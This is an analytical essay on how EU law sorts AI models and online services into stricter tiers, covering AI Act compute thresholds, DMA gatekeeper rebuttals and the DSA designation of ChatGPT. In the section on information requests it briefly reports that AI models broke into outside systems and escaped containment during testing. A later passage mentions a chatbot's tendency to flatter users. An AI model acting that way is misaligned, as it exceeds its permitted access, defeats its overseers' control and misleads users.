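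A published list would be easy to find, so its absence from these pages suggests that none has been published. The evidence on alerts is weaker, because an alert could exist without outsiders knowing. The implementing regulation requires publication of the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for confidential material, but does not specifically require publication of alerts.

Confidentiality may explain part of the delay, because an entry for a model still in training would reveal an unannounced product. This explanation is less convincing for models that have been on sale for a year.

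The missing list matters most to people outside the large laboratories. A company that further trains someone else's model, and can't estimate the compute used to train the original, has to use a substitute limit. This limit is 100 times higher for systemic-risk models than for other models. Without a list, the company has to ask the original provider which limit applies, or guess.

### The first information requests

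The AI Office evidently has some idea of which models belong in the tier. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information, dated 24 August 2026, to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name them. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. Such requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation.

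According to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, the AI Office asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their stricter duties. The Office must therefore have sorted the recipients before it wrote to them, so it probably keeps its own working list. If the code drafters' estimate of 5 to 15 such providers still holds, at least half of the recipients got only the ordinary questions.

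That working list seems to come largely from the companies. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says that the AI Office had received information since August 2025 and discussed compliance with providers, and that it still prefers these discussions to using its formal powers. Mätzler interprets the requests to mean that the Office expects providers to have checked for themselves whether they meet the criteria for systemic risk.

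This works only if companies are forthcoming. In March 2026, an AI Office official complained that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, although some smaller ones had been open (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Larger providers are also the most likely to have models above 10^25 FLOP.

The AI Office has since opened other channels. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a way for companies that build on a model to report problems. The office also gets information from public incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that their models had broken into outside systems during testing. The AI Office later sent both companies further questions, some of them from the scientific panel. It asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment and whether the EU was affected.

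None of this lets the Office independently verify training compute. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including those about compute. For a model below the threshold, the Office may not even have a declaration to check.

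## Rebuttals and below-threshold designations under the Digital Markets Act

As far as is known, no provider has rebutted the AI Act's compute presumption, and the Commission has not designated a model below the threshold. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) combines a numerical presumption with individual decisions in much the same way, and companies have been contesting it since 2023. Its cases are therefore the best available evidence of how this kind of law works in practice.

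The Act covers ten kinds of service that businesses use to reach customers, which it calls core platform services. They include app stores, search engines, social networks, operating systems and cloud computing. When the Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper, it lists the services concerned, and the company must follow the Act's rules for each of them. For example, it must let users take their data elsewhere and switch between software applications. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide annual turnover (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*).

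Competition law already restrained dominant companies, but only after the conduct had occurred and each case had been investigated at length. According to the General Court's judgment in *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), EU legislators wanted rules that apply in advance, including to companies that are not dominant under competition law. The General Court is the lower of the EU's two courts and hears companies' challenges to Commission decisions.

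### Article 3

Article 3(1) sets three qualitative conditions, and a gatekeeper must meet all of them. Article 3(2) sets numerical thresholds for each condition, and a company that reaches them is presumed to meet that condition.

| Condition | Numbers that raise the presumption |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same service in at least three member states |
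| A core platform service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| An entrenched and durable position, now or foreseeably in the near future | Those user numbers in each of the last three financial years |

A company that meets all the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. Under Article 3(5), the company can argue in its notification that, "exceptionally", it doesn't satisfy one of the three conditions even though it meets the thresholds. The Commission can reject the arguments at once if they don't "manifestly" call the presumption into question. If they do, it can open a market investigation, a longer inquiry that ends with a decision on whether to designate the company.

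The AI Act's rebuttal rule has nearly the same wording, but contesting the presumption is less burdensome for a company under the Digital Markets Act. Gatekeeper duties start six months after designation, so a company has none for a service that the Commission is still investigating, whereas an AI provider must comply while it waits for a decision.

Under Article 3(8), the Commission can designate a company that misses one or more of the thresholds, but it must first show through a market investigation that the company meets all three conditions. It considers the company's size, market position and user numbers, how hard it is for users to leave, and whether the company benefits from network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it.

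### Successful rebuttals

In September 2023, according to Wolters Kluwer's *A Game of Hide and Seek*, the Commission designated six gatekeepers for 22 services, all of which had met the thresholds. The Commission immediately accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not gateways, although they also met the thresholds. It referred four more services for market investigation: Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing search engine, Edge browser and advertising service.

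The Commission decided not to designate any of the four, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission closes market investigations on Microsoft’s and Apple’s services* reports. The investigations ran from 5 September 2023 to 12 February 2024, just over five months. The iMessage case took a little over seven months from Apple's notification on 3 July.

Apple first argued that iMessage was not the kind of messaging service the Act covers, according to the General Court's later judgment in Apple's case. The Commission disagreed. But it found that businesses don't use iMessage widely, as MacRumors' *Apple's iMessage Avoids EU's Digital Markets Act Regulation* (2024) reported, so it did not designate the service. Designation might have required Apple to let WhatsApp and other services connect to iMessage.

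A service can have 10,000 business users and still not be widely used by businesses, because that is an average of only about 370 in each of the 27 member states. The threshold is low for a product with tens of millions of ordinary users, and rebuttal lets the Commission correct for that.

Microsoft's services were large in absolute terms but small compared with their main rivals. Google Search is far bigger than Bing, and Chrome is far bigger than Edge. A recital of the Act allows the Commission to consider this sort of comparison, since it refers to a service's importance within the overall scale of that activity. The General Court gave a judgment concerning the Microsoft decision in September 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), so Microsoft's success with the Commission in 2024 should not be treated as final.

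Apple again avoided designation in February 2026, for Apple Ads and Apple Maps. The European Commission's *Commission finds Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated* (2026) explains that relatively few people in the EU use Apple Maps and that Apple Ads is a very small part of the online advertising sector. The Commission said it would keep watching both services in case that changed.

### ByteDance v Commission

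ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, lost its challenge to its designation as a gatekeeper. It notified the Commission on 3 July 2023, received the Commission's preliminary views on 26 July and answered them a week later. On 5 September the Commission rejected its arguments without a market investigation and designated it. ByteDance sued that November and asked the General Court to suspend the decision until the case was decided. The court refused, so the duties began in March 2024, four months before the judgment.

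By then ByteDance accepted that it met the thresholds. TikTok had 125 million end users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the required number. But ByteDance disputed that these numbers showed it met any of the three conditions.

On market impact, ByteDance argued that its high market value came mainly from China and that its EU turnover was low. That turnover was below the €7.5 billion threshold in all three years. The General Court replied that the turnover and market-value thresholds are alternatives, so missing one isn't enough to defeat the presumption. Low turnover could still count alongside other arguments. The court accepted the Commission's view that ByteDance's global value and TikTok's large EU audience together showed financial strength and the potential to make money from those users.

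ByteDance also denied that TikTok was an important gateway. Many of its users also use rival platforms ("multi-homing"), so businesses can reach them elsewhere. TikTok was also smaller than Facebook and Instagram, and ByteDance had no wider ecosystem of services to tie users in. According to *Digital Markets Act* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the court gave more weight to TikTok's growth to half the size of those two networks within a few years, and to how much time young people spent on it.

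Finally, ByteDance argued that it was a challenger whose position Meta and Alphabet had successfully attacked with their own short-video services, Reels and Shorts. The court agreed that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, but found that it had since strengthened its position despite those services. The court also found some errors in the Commission's assessment, but none affected the outcome.

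The most important part of the judgment for other laws is the standard of proof. ByteDance argued that raising doubts should be enough to force a market investigation, but the court required a company's arguments to show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is called into question. They need not conclusively disprove it. The court also held that evidence other than figures is admissible if it relates directly to the presumptions, but that arguments about market definition or the economic benefits of the company's conduct are not.

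ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, and 15 judges heard the case in May 2026. ByteDance's lawyer said that 70 to 80 percent of TikTok users also use several other platforms, according to *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court* (Foo, 2026). The Commission's lawyer answered that particular groups of users may still depend on TikTok. ByteDance also complained that the General Court's standard would make it excessively difficult for any company to succeed, according to Wolters Kluwer's report of the hearing, *Take a Big Basket Everyone Looks Small*.

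The record doesn't support that last complaint well. Apple's rebuttals for Apple Ads and Apple Maps succeeded more than a year and a half after the General Court announced the standard. They were easier cases than TikTok, but a presumption works as it should when companies can rebut it in easy cases and not in hard ones.

On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice, proposed dismissing the appeal. The opinion doesn't bind the court and covers only part of the case, as Schrepel (2026) explains in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*. The court had apparently not ruled by early December, more than three years after the designation.

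Biondi would keep the "high degree of plausibility" standard and require arguments with "no easily identifiable weaknesses". In return, the Commission would have to open a market investigation whenever a company met that standard, although under Article 3(5) it only "may" do so. The company would also have to submit all its evidence with the notification.

Schrepel, a critic of the Act, objects that this reverses the ordinary rules of competition law, under which the authority bears the burden of proof and a company can produce new evidence even in court. That description is fair, but legislators chose to put the burden on the company, and a presumption that any doubt could rebut would save the Commission little work.

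If EU courts read the AI Act's similar wording in the same way, AI providers would be in a harder position than ByteDance, because a developer that has to notify before training has only forecasts to submit, not the years of usage data available to a social network. The weaknesses of forecasts are easy to identify, so the outcome would depend heavily on whether the Commission is willing to consider later evidence.

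### Disputes over what to count

A company can also try to get under a threshold by disputing what the Commission counts as a single service. Apple argued that the versions of its App Store on different devices were separate services. On 8 July 2026 the General Court held that they are a single service because they all connect app developers with users, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). Had Apple won, it could have kept the less popular versions outside the Act. The Commission likewise treats successive versions of an AI model from one large pre-training run as a single model.

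In March 2024, Meta asked the European Commission to remove Facebook Marketplace from its designation, saying that it had taken business users off the service and left it to private buyers and sellers. The Commission agreed more than 13 months later, on 23 April 2025, after finding that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024.

Marketplace could shed its business users, but the developer of an AI model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP cannot reduce that figure afterwards. The developer can plan a smaller training run beforehand, or argue that the model has fallen behind its competitors.

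### iPadOS and cloud computing

The first service the Commission designated despite its being below the thresholds was iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system. The Commission opened its investigation on 5 September 2023 and designated iPadOS on 29 April 2024. It found that iPadOS had eleven times the required number of business users and only slightly too few end users, whose number it expected to rise. It also cited the high cost of launching a rival operating system and the valuable customers that businesses could reach through iPadOS, according to LexBlog's *When the Rubber Hits the Digital Road* (2025). Apple had to comply by 29 October 2024.

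A slightly lower threshold would have covered this case. Cloud computing is different because the thresholds measure the wrong thing. Cloud providers rent computing power mostly to other companies, so their individual users are hard to count. Someone who books a hotel through a website that runs on Amazon's servers may not know that Amazon is involved, and it isn't obvious whether Amazon should count that person as a user.

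The European Commission opened investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure on 18 November 2025. It told the companies on 25 June 2026 that it expected to designate them, and designated them on 8 December. In *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, the Commission describes them as the two largest cloud providers in the EU, with leading positions that have lasted nearly two decades. It found that proprietary technical features make it hard for businesses to switch, and that heavy investment in AI services reinforces this dependence. The companies have until June 2027 to comply.

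| Case | Start | Decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok: rebuttal rejected | Notification, 3 July 2023 | 5 September 2023 | About 2 months |
| iMessage, Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising: rebuttals accepted | Investigation, 5 September 2023 | 12 February 2024 | Just over 5 months |
| iPadOS: designated below the thresholds | Investigation, 5 September 2023 | 29 April 2024 | Nearly 8 months |
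| AWS and Azure: designated below the thresholds | Investigation, 18 November 2025 | 8 December 2026 | Nearly 13 months |

Faisal (2026) reported in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* that Amazon said it would go to court and Microsoft complained that the Commission had left out Google Cloud. Kirkwood puts the worldwide market shares at about 28 percent for AWS, 21 percent for Azure and 14 percent for Google Cloud. The Commission may have good reasons to stop after the second company, but a threshold would have let it justify the cutoff with a number. Microsoft's argument may not succeed in court, since the General Court held in ByteDance's case that the Commission must judge each company individually and isn't bound by its decisions about others.

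It is also unclear how well the Act's duties suit the cloud. Kirkwood observes that few of them were written with cloud computing in mind. A third investigation, into whether the Act can deal with unfair practices in the cloud, is still open. The Commission may update the duties depending on the result, according to Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act*.

### AI assistants as gatekeepers

The cloud decisions cover the infrastructure on which many companies run AI, but not AI assistants themselves. As of early December 2026, there was no clear public sign that the Commission had designated an assistant under the Digital Markets Act or begun investigating whether to designate one. ChatGPT's designation as a search engine, described in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), came under the Digital Services Act and doesn't make OpenAI a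 gatekeeper.

Chatbots are not one of the Act's ten kinds of service, so the Commission would have to fit a chatbot into an existing one. It might treat one as a search engine or as a "virtual assistant", which the Act defines as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling devices. A chatbot that only answers questions would not obviously qualify as a virtual assistant, but one that books flights and orders groceries probably would.

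The three-year requirement would delay any presumption. If an assistant first passed both user thresholds in 2025, it would need to do so again in 2026 and 2027, and the presumption could not apply before 2028. The Commission could act sooner under Article 3(8), since a foreseeable entrenched position is enough, but that would require a market investigation. The three completed so far for services below the thresholds took about eight to thirteen months.

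### Applying the record to AI models

The time difference is the part of this record most relevant to the AI Act. The presumption let the Commission designate TikTok within about two months over ByteDance's objections, while the cases below the thresholds took roughly four to six times as long. The full difference is larger, because the times for iPadOS and the cloud exclude the period before the Commission decided to investigate. A developer may replace a model in less time than the AWS case took. The AI Act doesn't require a market investigation before a designation, so the Commission could move faster, but it would still have to gather evidence and hear the provider.

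The three services designated below the thresholds belonged to Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, which were already gatekeepers for other services. AWS was also already known to be important. These cases are therefore weak evidence that the Commission could find a small model with unexpected abilities, made by a company it had never dealt with.

The comparison is weakest on the harms the two laws are meant to prevent. An app has less power over businesses if they can reach the same customers through five other apps, so multi-homing was a sensible argument for ByteDance to make, even though it failed. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen is no less dangerous when five other models can do the same. The danger also doesn't take three years to become entrenched, since a model can have this ability on the day it is released.

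Delay in designation also does more harm with AI. A cloud customer who pays unfair charges for an extra year may get the money back or switch provider later, but if a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model during that year, a later designation can't retrieve the copies.

The AI Act nevertheless ranks models against their competitors, so a provider could win a rebuttal much as Apple did with Apple Maps, by showing that its product is far behind the leaders. That is a good reason to drop the extra duties for a map service, but an AI model that has fallen far behind can still have all the abilities that made it dangerous when it was new.

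## The Digital Services Act: from user counts to named services

The Digital Services Act regulates companies that carry, host or index other people's content online, and its stricter tier starts at 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Unlike the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, it gives a company above the threshold no way to rebut its designation, even by showing that its service is harmless or that a rival is much bigger.

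On 25 April 2023, the European Commission named both Google Search, which has 364 million users in the EU, and Microsoft's Bing, which has 119 million, under the Digital Services Act. Bing's smaller size relative to Google Search did not prevent this, although it was part of the reason Bing avoided gatekeeper status under the Digital Markets Act.

### From a published count to a decision

The procedure starts with Article 24(2), which requires platforms and search engines, with an exception for small firms, to publish their average number of monthly "active recipients" in the EU over the past six months. They must update the figure at least every six months.

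An active recipient of a platform is anyone who sees content on it, with or without an account. For a search engine, the person has to enter a query and see results. According to a recital, providers should, where possible, avoid counting someone twice for using both the app and the website, but the Act doesn't require them to track people to do this.

These rules give services a lot of latitude in how they report user numbers. According to the European Commission's list of designated services, LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million logged-out site visits. The logged-in figure puts LinkedIn barely over the threshold. A generous reading of the visits figure would put it far above, though one person can make many visits. The list gives Booking.com's figure only as "above 45" million.

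Article 33 allows but does not require the Commission to set a common method for counting users in a delegated act. In practice, the Commission uses the companies' own numbers (Euronews, 2025). According to a note on the list, the Commission publishes those numbers without accepting the method used to calculate them.

A service can't stay out of the stricter tier simply by reporting a low number of users or none at all, because the Commission can also use other information. If it does, it must first give the company ten working days to comment on its preliminary findings. The list gives Pornhub's audience as "above 45" million and attributes that figure to the Commission, not to the company.

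Once the Commission finds that a service has reached 45 million users, about a tenth of the EU's population, it formally designates the service by name. The extra duties begin four months after it notifies the provider. Designated services must assess the systemic risks they create, reduce them, submit to independent audits, keep a public archive of advertisements and give researchers access to some of their data. They also pay an annual fee towards the cost of their supervision. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover, and the Commission has fined three designated services: X (€120 million), Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million).

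Crossing the threshold does not by itself trigger these extra duties. Until the Commission designates it, a service with 60 million users has the same duties as one with 20 million. Both must publish an accurate count of their users and follow the Act's general rules.

How quickly the Commission acts therefore matters a great deal, but Article 33, unlike the Digital Markets Act, sets no deadline for designation. The first round was still quick. Companies had to publish their first user counts by 17 February 2023, and the Commission named 19 services 67 days later. The total had reached 28 by the end of August 2026.

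### How a designation ends

A service enters and leaves the tier by Commission decision, and its duties end four months after the Commission notifies the provider of its removal. The Commission can remove a service only after it has spent a full year below the threshold, so the duties continue for at least 16 months after the service's audience falls below that level, and longer if the Commission is slow to decide.

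Stripchat, an adult webcam site, is the example so far of a service losing its designation. The European Commission designated it on 20 December 2023 and ended the designation on 27 May 2025, after determining for itself that the site had fewer than 45 million users. The stricter duties continued to apply until late September 2025. If the Commission notified the company promptly on both occasions, the duties applied for about 17 months.

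Leaving the list of designated services is harder than joining it, which is sensible for services near the threshold. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the gaming platform Roblox declared 46.6 million users, only 1.6 million above the threshold, and that the pornography site XNXX is listed at exactly 45 million. One poor half-year could take either of them below it. If they left the list immediately and returned six months later, they might spend more effort setting up and dismantling compliance teams than reducing risk.

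A company that leaves the tier by shrinking also remains answerable for its earlier obligations, though it can avoid future ones. The Commission opened formal proceedings against Stripchat on the same day it ended the company's designation, and issued preliminary findings in March 2026, six months after the extra duties had lapsed. Those findings presumably concern the period when the duties still applied.

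### Zalando and the shoppers it couldn't separate

Because no rebuttal is available, a company that wants to avoid designation has to challenge either the user count or the law. Zalando, a Berlin-based fashion retailer, mainly disputed the count. RTÉ described its case as the first challenge by a company against the Act.

Zalando sells its own stock and also lets other sellers offer goods through its Partner Programme. Only the Partner Programme makes it an online platform, because only that part of the business carries someone else's content. The Commission counted more than 83 million monthly users. Zalando replied that its direct sales shouldn't count (Law Society of Ireland, *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge*, 2025) and that far fewer people were exposed to the third-party sellers.

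The argument mattered because the choice of which users to count could decide whether Zalando met the threshold. On the Commission's current list, Zalando reports 74.5 million users for its retail business, which is well above the threshold, and 26.8 million for third-party content, which is well below it.

The General Court dismissed the case (T-348/23) on 3 September 2025, as the Court of Justice of the European Union announced the same day. It agreed that Zalando was a platform because of the Partner Programme. But a search for black boots on the site shows Zalando's own boots and a partner's boots on the same page, and Zalando could not tell which of its users had seen partners' goods. The Commission could therefore treat all 83 million users as active recipients, according to Digital Watch's *CJEU confirms Zalando's status as very large online platform under DSA*.

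The Act contains no formal presumption, but this reasoning works rather like one. A company that claims part of its audience doesn't count needs data that separate that part from the rest, and without such data everyone counts. That seems fair, since the company, not the Commission, designs the website. It also gives companies a reason to keep better records. Zalando now publishes two figures, but publishing the lower one had not ended its designation as of November 2026.

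The court also rejected Zalando's arguments on legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality. It noted that large platforms can help to spread dangerous or illegal goods. Zalando had told heise online that its curated business model poses no systemic risk. That argument would have begun a rebuttal under the Digital Markets Act, but it could not prevent designation under Article 33 of the Digital Services Act, which depends only on user numbers.

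Zalando said it would appeal to the Court of Justice and complained to Euronews (2025) that the lack of a common counting method makes the law's application "incoherent" and uneven. LinkedIn's two figures give this complaint some support, but it was a weak argument for a company that couldn't produce a reliable count of its own.

### Amazon's attack on the threshold

Amazon could not argue that it fell below the threshold, because its European store has 181.3 million users on the Commission's list, four times the required number. It instead challenged Article 33 itself, arguing among other things that the extra duties interfered with its freedom to conduct a business and that the law treated online marketplaces unfairly by grouping them with social networks. Like Zalando, it denied that its store created the kind of systemic risk the Act targets.

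The General Court dismissed that challenge too, on 19 November 2025 (T-367/23). It accepted that the duties interfere with a company's freedom and impose real costs. But it found that legislators have wide discretion in such matters and made no manifest error in deciding that marketplaces with more than 45 million users can pose systemic risks, for example by spreading illegal products. Amazon said it would appeal.

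The judgment matters for any law that uses a round number as a threshold. The General Court asked whether the number was a reasonable way to identify the class as a whole. If courts required legislators to justify including each service above the threshold, it would lose its main advantage. Together with the Zalando judgment, the ruling means companies can argue only about how many users they have.

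### Two fee judgments about where a counting method belongs

User numbers also largely determine the annual supervisory fee a designated service pays, up to a ceiling of 0.05 percent of its worldwide annual net income. To count users for the fee, the Commission devised a common method and applied it in a decision addressed to each company, rather than relying on self-reported counts.

Meta and TikTok both sued, and on 10 September 2025, a week after the Zalando judgment, the General Court annulled the fee decisions (T-55/24 and T-58/24). It held that the method was an essential part of calculating the fee, so the Commission had to adopt it in a delegated act, which the European Parliament and the member states can block, rather than in decisions about particular companies. The court did not find that the companies owed nothing or that the Commission had miscounted. It kept the decisions in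 effect for up to twelve months so that the Commission could replace them. The judgments did not affect the designations.

Zalando lost its case, in which it complained that the Commission had no common method for counting users. Seven days later, Meta and TikTok won theirs because the Commission had adopted such a method in the wrong form. The two outcomes are consistent because they concern different provisions. Article 33 permits a designation without a common method, but a fee in euros requires a figure that is comparable across companies. Whether a service has 120 million users or 150 million usually makes no difference to its designation, but it affects the fee.

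The fee judgments also show that the Commission may use a decision naming a company to apply a general rule to that company, but not to create the rule.

### ChatGPT reaches 45 million

Unusually, nobody seriously disputed ChatGPT's user count. OpenAI publishes a figure for "ChatGPT search", the features ChatGPT uses to look things up on the web. Search Engine Land reported that this figure had risen from 11.2 million to 41.3 million by the end of March 2025, just short of the threshold. OpenAI's next published figure was nearly three times as high.

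| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million | Nothing, as the figure was below the threshold |
| 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million | The Commission began an assessment in October 2025 |
| 31 March 2026 | 159.1 million | The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 |
| 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million | The extra duties start in January 2027 |

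OpenAI had published the 120.4 million figure by 21 October 2025, when a post quoted by Travel Tomorrow drew attention to it. The next day a Commission spokesperson confirmed that an assessment had begun, and the assessment took a little over ten months from then.

The Commission had aimed to finish its assessment in the first quarter of 2026, according to a written answer cited in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. On 10 April its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that officials were still assessing the information, according to Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026). OpenAI published the higher figure on 27 April, and Brandstätter (2026) reported in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* that the classification remained open. At the end of July, Stan (2026)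 reported in *ChatGPT, Roblox set for the EU's strictest platform rules* that the decision could come as soon as August, and it came on 31 August.

The full delay is longer than ten months. The six-month average was 41.3 million at the end of March 2025 and rising fast, so it probably passed 45 million within weeks. But providers report only twice a year, and OpenAI had no duty to tell anyone sooner. The duties start in January 2027, more than a year and a half after the average probably passed 45 million.

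Some rules did apply during this period. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission and OpenAI had both treated ChatGPT as subject to the Act's general obligations for search engines since 2024. The obligations that depend on designation were missing, namely the risk assessment, the audit and researchers' access to data.

The Commission hasn't published a full explanation of the delay. The most likely reason is that it knew ChatGPT had enough users but hadn't decided what kind of service it was. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* notes that ChatGPT had been over the threshold for some time while its classification was under debate. The threshold of 45 million users applies only to online platforms and search engines, so a service's user count matters only once it has been classified as one of these.

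### Why a search engine

The Act's stricter tier covers only online platforms and search engines. A platform stores content for its users and spreads it to the public, as Reddit does. A search engine lets people search "in principle, all websites" with a query on any subject, and returns results in any format.

The last words help the Commission because they don't require a list of links. A paragraph that ChatGPT writes from a web search can therefore count as a result. Vermeulen and Lemoine made a similar argument in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain web access. Search is now part of the ordinary product, and people can make ChatGPT search their browser's default search engine.

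The European Commission gave its reasoning in two sentences. It said that ChatGPT can respond to users' prompts, "including by searching the web", and is therefore "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". As of early November, the Commission still listed the decision as not yet available, so those two sentences are most of what the public has of its reasoning.

The platform label would have been a poor fit for most of what ChatGPT does, because a private conversation isn't spread to the public and the text comes from the model rather than from another user. The label might have suited some features, such as customised versions of ChatGPT that users share.

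Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, sees a further reason for the choice. Platform law protects companies from liability for what their users upload, a principle called safe harbour. Calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that the model's output is someone else's material, which OpenAI might have welcomed. This worry is reasonable but a little overstated. The Act's protection for hosting covers information that a user provides. The platform label would have helped OpenAI argue for that protection, but the company would still have had to convince a court that an answer written by its own model was such information.

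Tobias Mast, a legal scholar quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026), considers the classification reasonable but expects some provisions to fit badly. Lawmakers designed the Act for services that distribute other people's content. Search engines were already an odd case, and chatbots are odder because they also create their own content.

The search-engine tier had only two members before ChatGPT. With 159.1 million declared users, it entered above Bing and well below Google Search.

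### What starts in January 2027

According to the European Commission, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must assess and reduce risks including the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. The Commission shares supervision with Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, because OpenAI's European subsidiary is in Dublin.

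Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the risk assessment to cover how ChatGPT selects and cites its sources, because the Act protects media pluralism and a chatbot's citations affect which publishers people see. Approved researchers will be able to request internal data to study systemic risks. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using that right to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. Shortly before the designation, OpenAI announced that it would let companies advertise in ChatGPT across Europe, so it will have to publish an archive of those advertisements.

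These duties apply to a finished product, which the AI Act's stricter tier mostly doesn't cover. The AI Act requires OpenAI to evaluate a model, while the Digital Services Act, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* observes, lets the Commission demand changes to the application through which people use that model.

### The search function or the whole chatbot

The Commission lists "ChatGPT" as the designated service, but the user count beside it covers only ChatGPT search. It is unclear from the two sentences in the press release whether the duties apply to the whole product or only to search.

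Vermeulen and Lemoine call the search users only a slice of ChatGPT's audience in the EU, and most of what people do with a chatbot doesn't require a web search. Drawing on a report by Politico, Stan gives the example of a local election. Someone who asks ChatGPT to name the candidates should now be covered by the Act, but someone who talks with it about whom to vote for may not be, although misinformation could easily come up in that conversation.

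Bertuzzi reported that a cross-party group of Members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in December 2025 whether search and conversation were one service or two, and whether treating them as two would leave gaps in the rules.

Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the risk assessment could cover the conversations even if the designation rests on search alone. Article 34 requires a designated provider to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems", and they think there is a case that the chat function is a related system. Even if it is not, they say, the assessment must still cover how the underlying model works, from its training data to the ranking of its output, because this shapes the answers that search users receive.

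The press release gives them some support. The Commission says it gains powers to examine the functionalities behind the services "and, where applicable, any related system". The list of risks also helps them. If the duty to protect users' mental well-being applied only to web searches, it would miss most of the situations in which a chatbot might do harm, such as a lonely teenager talking to it every night for a month. But the Commission wrote that list for Reddit and Roblox too, so it doesn't prove much about ChatGPT.

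One of the AI Act's recitals gives a further hint. It treats a general-purpose model embedded in a designated search engine as subject to the Digital Services Act's risk-management rules. The corresponding AI Act duties are then presumed to be fulfilled unless significant other risks emerge. This fits Vermeulen and Lemoine's fallback argument well but gives less support to their main one, because it concerns the model's use in the search engine and not its other uses.

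The broad reading is doubtful. "Related systems" most naturally means systems that serve the designated service, such as the algorithm that ranks its results or chooses its advertisements. Here the relationship is closer to the reverse, because ChatGPT was a chatbot before it could search, and search is one of several tools the chatbot uses. Treating the main product as an accessory to one of its features is strained, but perhaps possible, because the Act doesn't say that a related system has to be the smaller part.

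Earlier designations also seem narrower in scope than their names suggest. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking and not for its messaging, although the list says simply "Snapchat". They cite this to show that the Commission doesn't usually separate a service's functions when naming it, but it also shows that the duties can exclude a function that the name covers. Similarly, in the Zalando judgment, the court counted all of Zalando's users because it couldn't tell them apart, yet held that only the Partner Programme, and not the company's own retail business, was a platform.

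OpenAI has the separate count that Zalando lacked, which would probably help it if it wanted to argue for a narrow scope. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a page on its help site, takes no explicit position on what the designation covers, but it defines the service it counts as "our online search features". It adds that OpenAI calculated the figure solely to meet its obligations under the Act and that nobody should rely on it for anything else. This is consistent with a narrow reading, but OpenAI wrote the page to meet a reporting duty, not to settle a dispute about scope.

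The Commission hasn't taken a firm public position either. In 2025 its spokespeople said that language models could fall under the Act case by case, and Agence Europe reported that this might include models integrated into a service the Commission had already designated. That would cover a chatbot built into Google Search. It gives less guidance on ChatGPT, where the search engine is built into the chatbot.

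Some of the confusion arises because the duties differ in scope. The risk assessment can reach quite far, because Article 34 refers to related systems and to how people use the service. Other duties are tied more closely to the search engine itself. OpenAI could consistently be required to assess how its model's tendency to flatter users affects the answers it gives after a web search, but have no duty under the stricter tier for a conversation in which the model never searches. This is probably the most defensible reading of the current text, though it would leave out much of what worries people about chatbots.

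It would also be awkward to apply, because the same model decides during a conversation whether to search. A user may discuss her symptoms for twenty minutes before the model looks up a clinic and continues the discussion using what it found. Only the last part clearly involves a search engine, but the advice in it depends on the earlier conversation. OpenAI could unintentionally move the boundary by adjusting how readily the model searches, which would also raise or lower its user count.

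The Commission also cannot fill the gap simply by designating the chat function separately. It would first have to show that a conversation without a web search is a platform or a search engine, and neither is obvious. If it is neither, a chatbot that never searches the web could have 300 million users in the EU and remain outside the tier, even though an assistant that does search would qualify at 45 million.

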